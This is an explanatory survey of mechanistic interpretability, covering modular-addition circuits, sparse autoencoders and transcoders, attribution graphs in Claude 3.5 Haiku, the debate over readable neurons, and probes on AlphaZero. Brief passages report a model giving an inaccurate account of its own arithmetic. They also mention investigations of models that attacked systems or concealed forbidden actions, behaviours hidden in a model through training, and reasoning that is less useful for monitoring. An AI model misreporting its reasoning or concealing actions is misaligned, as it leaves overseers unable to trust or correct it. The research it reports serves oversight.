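Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn a different procedure. They used the name "Clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues had described. The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines of the two inputs, which an attention layer can do. Zhong and colleagues gradually weakened the attention layer until it gave both inputs the same fixed weight and could only add their points.

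Networks with fixed attention used what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The direction of the midpoint is half the sum of the two angles, so the hidden units have to double it. For 5 and 4 with p = 7, the midpoint is at 231.4°. Doubling this gives 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the angle for 2.

ReLU units can approximately double an angle, because two of them together can calculate an absolute value, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. At t = 30°, for example, |cos t| − |sin t| is 0.37 and cos 2t is 0.5. He and colleagues supported this kind of account by replacing the ReLU function in a trained network. The network remained 100% accurate with absolute values or squares, but its accuracy fell to 4% with a straight line, which can't double an angle.

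The Pizza gives each candidate the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. For 5 and 4, this distance is 0.90. But 5 and 1 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is near the centre and the right answer, 6, scores only 0.22. A network needs several circles to make up for this. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it was right 32.8% of the time. With three circles it was right 91.4% of the time, while a Clock network with three circles was always right.

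The extra factor also lets people predict which wrong answers will score closest to the right one. He et al. proved that these are 2a and 2b mod p when the units square their inputs and all frequencies are equally represented. For example, with a = 5, b = 4 and p = 7, the right answer 2 scores 2.5, the wrong answers 3 and 1 score 0.75, and all others score −1, apart from a common multiplier.

Zhong and colleagues distinguished the Pizza from the Clock by the scores. In a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula explained 75%. As they strengthened attention, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. But only 34% of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles. The others arranged them along lines or more complicated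 curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not decode in detail.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two procedures. They compared hundreds of networks and examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one Clock and one Pizza. In both, the signals entering the hidden units formed the flat disc that the Pizza predicts. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

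If they are right, the 2023 account of the middle step, in which the network multiplies cosines and sines, needs correcting. The tests in the table of losses could not reveal this, because they changed only what leaves the hidden units. The rest of the account would still hold, since both procedures start with points on a circle and end with waves that peak at a + b. However, the new networks learned from 90% of the pairs instead of 30%, so they are not exact copies of the network that Nanda and colleagues decoded.

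McCracken and colleagues describe more generally what all these networks have in common. The Chinese remainder theorem lets us find a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. For example, 10 is the only such number with remainders 3 and 10. The networks do something similar but less exact. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, such as those that differ by 8 when k = 14, and the right answer is the one that belongs to every group. At this level of description, the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. The more general description covers more networks but predicts less about any one of them, such as which sums will be hard for it.

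### Many explanations for one network

The disagreement over the Clock raises the question of whether the usual tests can single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways, such as by checking that at least one input is true and that not both are, or by checking for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

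Méloux and colleagues first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give all the right answers without the rest. They found 85, and could label the units of each as logic gates in an average of about 536 consistent ways. They then started from two candidate formulas and searched the network for places that could carry out the formulas' steps. A place counted only if changing its activity affected the output exactly as the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

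Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

A wrong explanation is less likely to fit the results for modular addition than those for "exclusive or", which has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise. The network with p = 113 produces more than 1.4 million scores, and five waves account for nearly all of their variation, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The explanation of the middle step is less secure, given the dispute over the Clock.

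Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, but someone who wants to know how the network really works does need one. For this second purpose, they suggest that an explanation should also have to justify leaving out any parts of the network.

### Proofs based on an explanation

Another way to test an explanation is to use it to prove something about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) did this for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, proving lower bounds on their accuracy. Running a network on every possible input would also prove such a bound, but it requires no understanding of the network and soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows.

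A good explanation shortens the proof because one argument can cover a whole group of inputs. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the proof has to allow for everything the explanation missed, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the method therefore favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. The main obstacle is small deviations that follow no pattern, because the proof must assume the worst case for each one, and these worst cases add up.

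In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied this standard to the hidden units of a Pizza network with p = 59. Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the hidden units and what comes out, but not how the units turn one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed, by trying all the inputs, that the units double the angle.

Yip and colleagues found that each unit calculates the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate the integral

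∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. Each unit has its own phase φ, and its outgoing weights have almost exactly twice that phase, as the formula requires. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over the units comes close to the true area. The same pattern appeared in another 150 networks.

Mathematicians have long known how to calculate an upper limit on the error of such a sum from the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve. Yip and colleagues could therefore calculate an upper limit on the error of the hidden units from the weights alone, without running any of the 3,481 pairs of inputs. They set out to prove that the error is smaller than the quantity the units are supposed to calculate, which is much weaker than proving that the network adds every pair correctly. The proof is useful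 as a measure of how well the explanation fits the weights. Nobody needs it to trust this network, because a computer can check all 3,481 answers almost instantly.

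## Claude 3.5 Haiku: whether the parts of a language model match human concepts

The network that adds modulo 113 has a single task, and researchers could check their explanation against every possible answer. A language model has no fixed set of tasks, and nobody knows in advance which concepts it might use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They traced how the model produced individual answers, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas.

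In Lipton's terms, the researchers were testing how decomposable the model is. But anyone explaining a network's parts must first decide what those parts are.

### Why one neuron can respond to several things

The obvious parts to compare with human concepts are the hidden units, which researchers on language models usually call neurons. Many neurons don't seem to stand for one familiar concept. In one small language model, a single neuron was active in academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. If each neuron stood for one familiar concept, people could label them one by one, much as doctors read the curves of the pneumonia model.

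A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Suppose a network with two neurons represents three topics:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer computes a feature's strength by multiplying the two activities by the numbers in that feature's row and adding the results. A text about Texas produces the activities (1, 0). This gives a strength of 1 for the Texas feature and −0.5 for each of the other two. A ReLU unit turns negative values into zero, so only the Texas feature remains active.

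A text about cooking in Texas produces (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87). The measured strengths of Texas and cooking are now both about 0.5, half their true values. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs of concepts in ordinary text. Someone who studied neuron 1 alone would find that all three topics affect it.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network with more features than neurons must have some neurons that respond to several features, but that this can also happen in a network without more features than neurons. For example, two neurons could represent two features as (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), and both neurons would respond to both features.

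### Rewriting activity as a sum of features

If features are combinations of neurons, researchers need a way to find the combinations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to do this from the first network's activity. It turns a list of activities x into a list of feature strengths f, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training minimizes the loss

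‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activity. The other term penalizes the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Each column of W_d is the combination of neurons for one feature. Researchers typically allow many more features than neurons and call the whole set of features a dictionary.

Suppose two neurons have the activities (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could describe this activity exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), for a total strength of 7, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), for a total of 5. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the description with one feature. (A strength of 4.95 gives a slightly lower loss still, because the penalty rewards understating.)

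A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in the network but not how the network calculates what comes next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda therefore explored *transcoders*, which learn to imitate an MLP layer, the part of a transformer that contains the neurons. A transcoder receives the layer's input and predicts its output through a wider set of features, few of which are active at once. In the loss, the layer's true output replaces x in the squared term:

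‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Researchers can then trace how features in one layer affect features in the next without going through thousands of neurons.

Lindsey and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later layer. It had 30 million features. They labeled a feature by reading examples of text in which it was active.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

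*Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper that introduced the method, applied it to a smaller model with 18 layers. The researchers replace a language model's MLP layers with the transcoder's features and run a prompt through the result. Because the features don't reproduce the original activity exactly, they add the difference at each point as an *error node*. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, from the original model. The corrected replacement gives the same output as the original on this one prompt.

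With the errors and attention patterns held fixed, a feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error nodes. If a feature for Texas received an input of 6, for example, the researchers might trace 4 to features for Dallas, 1.5 to features for the word "state" and 0.5 to errors. The arrows of the *attribution graph* represent these contributions. The researchers remove features and arrows that hardly affect the output, then group features with similar meanings by hand.

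An attribution graph covers one output for one prompt, so it resembles a post-hoc explanation in scope. But it is meant to describe the mechanism, which makes it one of the cases where Lipton's distinction between transparency and post-hoc explanation isn't sharp.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or memorized a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for "capital" activated features that promote the name of some capital. These and the Texas features then activated features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, so the researchers concluded that the model combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

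The graphs describe the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them by changing activity in the original model. They settled on their labels and groups before measuring the results.

| Change to Claude 3.5 Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas and "say Austin" features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | The "say a capital" and "say Austin" features weaken, but Texas hardly changes |
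| Suppress the "say a capital" features | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers had found the California features in a separate prompt about Oakland. This swap is the most convincing of the tests because few disruptions would produce the capital of California by chance. Suppressing a feature, by contrast, meant setting it to a negative multiple of its normal strength, which might disrupt a model in many ways. Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the new place was not a US state. Lindsey and colleagues think the features for those places may fit less naturally into this calculation.

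Some successful tests are not independent evidence, because the researchers hold activity at its changed values up to a chosen layer, and within those layers the measured effects must match the direct effects in the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly without writing out any steps. Lindsey and colleagues found two sets of features that worked in parallel:

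| Part of the answer | Features along the way |
|---|---|
| Approximate size | "add something near 57", then "add something near 36 to something near 60", then "the sum is near 92" |
| Last digit | "the second number ends in 9", then "add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9", then "the sum ends in 5" |

The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Like many people, the second route uses a memorized table for adding single digits, but people don't usually combine the table with a rough estimate. In the networks trained on modular addition, each frequency similarly narrowed the answer to a group of numbers.

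When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this answer contained the same features as before, not the method Claude described. The reply is partly right, since the model does look up the last digit of 6 + 9, but the carrying and the separate sum of the tens are the method taught in schools. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, but learned to add in a different way. Lipton had warned of this problem with a system that learned its explanations from what human players said about a game.

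The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in texts that contain no visible sums. One was a table of astronomical observations that each lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The latest had begun at 6 minutes past the hour, and the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume is from 1960, so volume 36 is from 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998.

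Someone who saw only the citation would probably have labelled the feature differently, perhaps as one for academic references. The intervention gives good reason to prefer the addition label. It doesn't explain how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition, or how it finds the two numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave both questions for future work.

### What the graphs leave out

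Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they call a biased sample, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. For example, they found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the rhyming couplets they studied. In the other half, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant features.

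No graph explains the model's attention patterns. The researchers copy these patterns from the original model, so a graph can show which information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. The error nodes are also unexplained, since they have no labels. If much of the influence passes through them, the graph explains little, however clear its other features are.

The transcoder can also misrepresent the order of the steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this in a small logical network whose calculation was known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. This gave the right outputs with fewer active features, which the usual penalty on feature strength can reward. There is only preliminary evidence of the same problem in real language models, where single-layer transcoders sometimes suggest a very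 different explanation from cross-layer ones.

For the Dallas prompt, this bias gives more reason to doubt the shortcut than the Texas step. A cross-layer feature could respond to "Dallas" early on and promote "Austin" directly, even if the model itself always used the Texas step. The Texas step appeared despite this bias, and the California swap also supports it.

Researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since worked together to replicate and extend the method, and published their results on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. Their work makes it less likely that the graphs depend on one company's model or software, but it doesn't remove the gaps.

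### Whether a feature exists, what it means and whether the model uses it

Calling something a "Texas feature" involves three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The claims are that the model's activity contains a stable pattern, that "Texas" describes when the pattern occurs, and that the model uses the pattern to produce its output.

The best-known challenge to the existence of features comes from experiments on untrained networks. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that the usual summary scores often fail to distinguish the resulting features from those of a trained model. One possible reason is that language already contains the patterns. A random network scrambles its inputs, but it can still keep the word "Texas" distinct from other words, so an autoencoder can recover it.

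The same work found that some features of trained models clearly come from learned calculations. The word "Texas" doesn't appear in the Dallas prompt, so the model must have supplied the connection. A feature that only responded to the word in the prompt would be poor evidence of learning. Lindsey and colleagues also described to the model a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although nobody had mentioned it, and the model suggested visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed those features, it suggested decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that it had also represented.

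Another objection is that the features depend on the dictionary. In the example with the activities (3, 4), the autoencoder would find two active features if the dictionary had room for only (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding (0.6, 0.8) leaves only that feature active, even though the neurons' activities haven't changed. In a larger dictionary, a feature for Texas may split into several narrower ones, and the general feature may stay inactive where a narrower one applies. One of the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku was mainly active in texts about the state's law and government. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model also reported different features.

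Features that split can still be real, since people also divide the world more or less finely. Lindsey and colleagues handle splitting by grouping related features, but this adds their own judgement to the graph. Because of splitting, two features may also look like separate mechanisms when they belong to the same one.

Some concepts may not suit a list of separate features. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* reports that language models represent the days of the week and the months as loops, and years in history as a smooth curve, much as the modular addition networks place numbers on a circle. A dictionary with seven features could give each day its own feature, but one with three would have to merge some days. Neither dictionary would show that Sunday is next to Monday, as the loop does.

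A feature can respond to a real pattern and still have the wrong label. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 words in a large collection of text, and people label it a Texas feature because 900 of those words are about Texas. If the collection contains 10,000 words about Texas, the feature is inactive on 91% of the words that the label covers. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature labelled "God" that could also become active on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Researchers who look only at the examples where a feature is most active will miss both kinds of error.

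A good label should therefore let someone predict activity on new text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use several such tests for neurons. They check whether a neuron's description makes it possible to detect the texts that activate it, to estimate how active it will be, and to write new text that activates it. They also compare neurons with random directions in the same space, which guards against labels that would seem to fit anything.

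An accurate label doesn't show that the model uses the feature. A model might carry information about the weather in a story without using it to predict the next word. Interventions can test whether the model uses a feature, and the Sacramento swap is good evidence that it does in one prompt.

Weak results on practical tasks are harder to interpret. *AxBench*, hosted on Neuronpedia, compared ways to steer a language model's behaviour and found that even simple methods did better than sparse autoencoders. According to Astral Codex Ten, attempts to use features for lie detection and similar work generally failed to beat simpler methods, such as the linear probe, which learns a single direction from labelled examples.

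A simple probe can outperform an autoencoder because it learns exactly the distinction that people care about, while an autoencoder has to describe everything in the model's activity. These results therefore don't prove that the features are unreal, but they do undermine a practical reason for building dictionaries, particularly when researchers already know what they are looking for. Lindsey and colleagues recommend their graphs mainly for finding hypotheses that nobody had thought of and then testing them with simpler tools. For example, someone who expected Claude to add by carrying could have built a probe for the carried 1 and never looked for an estimate near 92.

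### Whether the neurons were readable all along

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire questioned in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* whether researchers need dictionaries at all. Cammarata had helped establish the view that neurons are polysemantic. The classic example was a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. After looking at the images again, Cammarata concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activity in the opposite direction.

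Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things have extended from one meaning to related cases. A neuron in a language model that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to the letters "pr", but also to strings of encoded characters and to Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, and found that they were "pr" words too.

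In the image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. When the network's design was changed but its size and training data stayed the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If this holds more widely, some of the difficulty of interpreting neurons comes from how engineers build networks rather than from a general need to represent more features than there are neurons.

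The figures for language models depend more on what counts as readable. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% have one main meaning. A preliminary audit of the newer model Qwen3-32B put the figure at about 90%, and another 7% had two related meanings. These percentages count each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately.

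The 2023 requirement that a label predict a neuron's activity well was stricter than requiring "one main meaning". The sample size matters less, since a random sample of 500 gives an error of only about four percentage points. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work an important update but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also considers Cammarata's definition of a single meaning too loose.

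The history of the "do it yourself" neuron makes the connection between its meanings understandable, but someone who knew only that it detects "iy" would not expect it to respond to the full phrase. A count of meanings also depends on how finely people divide them. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses AI agents to sort a neuron's meanings into groups, found an average of about five groups per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 before its refinement step.

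Other evidence supports working with neurons without requiring each to have a single meaning. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a calculation involves about as few neurons as autoencoder features. They traced circuits through the neurons directly, which avoids the errors that a replacement for the MLP layers would introduce. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons are active on few inputs and that short descriptions can predict their activity. They allow a neuron to have several modes; for example, one neuron responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

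*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) applies single neurons to practical tasks. Neurons chosen for their apparent meaning detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model through further training.

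Nanda's other concern would remain even if every neuron had a correct label, because labelling a neuron doesn't show what it does in combination with others. The same difficulty arose with the coefficient for rooms in the rent model, even though that model had only two inputs.

### Explaining the weights instead of the activity

Features and neurons both describe a network's activity on a particular input. One limitation of sparse dictionaries, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), is that they divide up this activity and not the mechanisms behind it. *Parameter decomposition* starts from the mechanisms. It splits the network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and looks for a split in which only a few components are needed for each input.

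Suppose an invented layer represents Dallas as (0.6, 0.8) and Oakland as (0.8, −0.6), and has to turn them into Texas, (1, 1), and California, (1, −1). Its weights are the sum of two components:

| | Weights in the first row | Weights in the second row |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas to Texas | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Oakland to California | 0.8, −0.6 | −0.8, 0.6 |
| Whole layer | 1.4, 0.2 | −0.2, 1.4 |

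The numbers 1.4 and 0.2 mean nothing on their own, but each component stores one fact. For Dallas, the Texas component gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 in both rows, while the California component gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Deleting the California component therefore removes the answer for Oakland but leaves the answer for Dallas unchanged.

The same weights can also be split in many other ways, such as one component per row. The method has to find the useful split by testing which components the model doesn't need for a given input. This is a search, like training an autoencoder, so people still have to label the components and check the labels. The advantage is that the components account for the weights themselves, including those that control attention. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that researchers will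 use parameter decomposition for attention and other tools for the rest of the network.

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to understand. OpenAI's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* describes transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a person can follow them. In one example, the paper traces how a model trained on computer code closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single marks from double ones, and attention then copies the type to the end of the text.

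This resembles the Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote. But such networks take a lot of compute to train for what they can do, and they become harder to keep readable as they grow. Reading a sparse network also doesn't explain an existing model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which may have learned a different method for the same task.

### From complete explanations to narrower questions

Two of the largest research teams have moved away from trying to explain a whole language model. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific AI safety problems and measuring progress on them.

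Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey and colleagues had already written in 2025 that cross-layer transcoders were probably not the best long-term way to divide up a model.

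The change is partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In an early, harmless example, nobody could have learned from the model's own account how it added 36 and 59. Lindsey's team also investigates cases where models have attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions, and where it matters what the model represented internally when it acted.

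These narrower questions don't require a label for every part. If an investigator finds that a model represented a target as real, and that suppressing this representation changes what the model does, the finding is useful even if most of the network remains unexplained. Finding nothing is much less informative. Lindsey and colleagues cautioned in 2025 that finding no sign of danger with their method would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because the method might well have missed the calculation that mattered.

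## AlphaZero: chess concepts that people did not already have

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers labelled features with concepts they already had, such as "Texas". A language model learns from human text, so it may not be surprising that some of its features match human concepts. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is a harder case because it learned only by playing against itself. It became much stronger than any human player, and some of what it learned may not match any concept that chess players have. If people can understand an internal structure only when it matches a concept they already hold, those parts of AlphaZero will stay opaque however long people study them.

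AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result for the game. A search procedure uses the network to explore many continuations before choosing a move. The main body of the network has 20 layers, and the activity in each layer consists of 16,384 numbers.

### Reading a known concept with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple model that researchers train to read one known concept from a network's activity. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method. If z is the list of activities in one layer, the probe calculates

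g(z) = w · z + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that g(z) comes as close as possible to the true value of the concept. The network itself doesn't change. For a yes-or-no concept, another function turns the result into a probability.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained probes for many human chess concepts. They defined each concept with a formula. The "bishop pair", for example, is 1 if a player has bishops on both light and dark squares, and 0 otherwise. For harder concepts such as king safety, they used formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They also wrote 116 of their own.

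The researchers trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. A score of 1 means a probe is always right, and 0 means it does no better than guessing or always giving the average. A yes-or-no probe that is right 90% of the time therefore scores 0.8.

The researchers repeated this for every layer and for copies of the network saved at different points during a million training steps. They also trained probes on the raw board and on the untrained network. A high score from these probes would mean that the concept is easy to calculate from the position, regardless of what the network has learned.

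### Which concepts appear, and when

For many concepts, scores stayed low in every layer until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, scores typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. But concepts differed, as the table shows. Some of the table's details come from a longer preprint by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), and the entry on the bishop pair comes from *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026).

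| Concept | Result |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall evaluation | Above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 steps onwards |
| Opponent could checkmate in one move | Score rises throughout the network |
| Bishop pair | Clearest very late in training, in middle to late layers |
| Stockfish's score for threats | Peaks in an early layer, then drops sharply |
| Several concepts about pawns | Low in all layers |

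If a linear probe's accuracy drops in later layers, the network may have used the information and discarded it, or it may now represent the information in a way that the probe can't detect.

McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's expected result from the values of the concepts. Material, the total value of the pieces, began to matter after about 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility did not gain substantial weight until 32,000 steps. By 128,000 steps, the weights for the pieces were close to the values beginners learn.

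Before seeing these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the paper, compared games between versions of AlphaZero, looking only at the moves. He thought that the version after 32,000 training steps beat the one after 16,000 because it evaluated material better, and that the version after 64,000 had improved mainly in king safety. This order roughly matches the one in the statistical analysis.

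McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe's prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to allow for such captures because the program's search handles them separately. AlphaZero's network apparently looks at least one move ahead without search.

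### Why a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units calculate i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output copies the middle unit. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit from 5 to 500 leaves the output at 9.

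In trained networks, too, a probe can rely on features that the model does not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared such features with those that both the probe and the model relied on. Removing the shared features changed the model's output much more often.

The network may instead calculate something that usually accompanies the concept. Testing the probe on new positions won't reveal this if the two also occur together there. McGrath and colleagues say that their method measures correlation, not causation.

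Interventions like the one that replaced Texas with California can test whether a network uses a concept, but they may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal play. Changing the chess position instead is awkward because chess concepts overlap. For example, if a threatened queen is shielding its king, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check.

A failed probe is not conclusive either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the activity for an object changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, probes read the count well from activity that no longer affected the answer.

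*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) provides better evidence of use for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. In difficult tactical positions, the researchers changed the network's activity one square at a time. Changes at squares that pieces would move to later in the best line had an unusually large effect on the choice of the current move. A network may still play the wrong move after looking ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles whose solutions appeared in a chess network's earlier layers but not in its final choice, and attributes this to learned preferences that override the look-ahead.

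### Looking for concepts that nobody has named

A probe can only find a concept that someone has already defined. McGrath and colleagues suspected that their list of concepts mainly covered what happens in the earlier layers. When they broke down the later layers' activity without using human concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns they found.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started instead from AlphaZero's choices. They looked at positions where two late versions of the program preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. In each position, they compared the continuation that the search chose with others that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v, a list of weights like a probe's, for which

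v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

at every step t. Here zₜ⁺ is a layer's activity in the chosen line and zₜ⁻ its activity in a rejected line. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality. From all the directions that meet the conditions, the method picks the one with the smallest total weight, which leaves most weights at zero.

Suppose a layer has only two activities:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
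|---|---|---|
| First position | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Second position | (4, 2) | (2, 3) |

A direction of all zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so we require a difference of at least 1. The smallest direction is then (0.5, 0), which gives 1.5 against 0.5 in the first position and 2 against 1 in the second. The first activity might represent a goal of AlphaZero's play.

It might also be an accident, because with 16,384 activities and only a few positions, some direction will almost always separate the two lines. Much therefore depends on how Schut and colleagues filtered the results.

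### Filtering for teachability and novelty

For each direction, the researchers collected other positions, which they call prototypes, that met the same conditions. As a student, they used an earlier, weaker copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. If a direction reflects a real idea, examples should help the student with new cases. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the directions.

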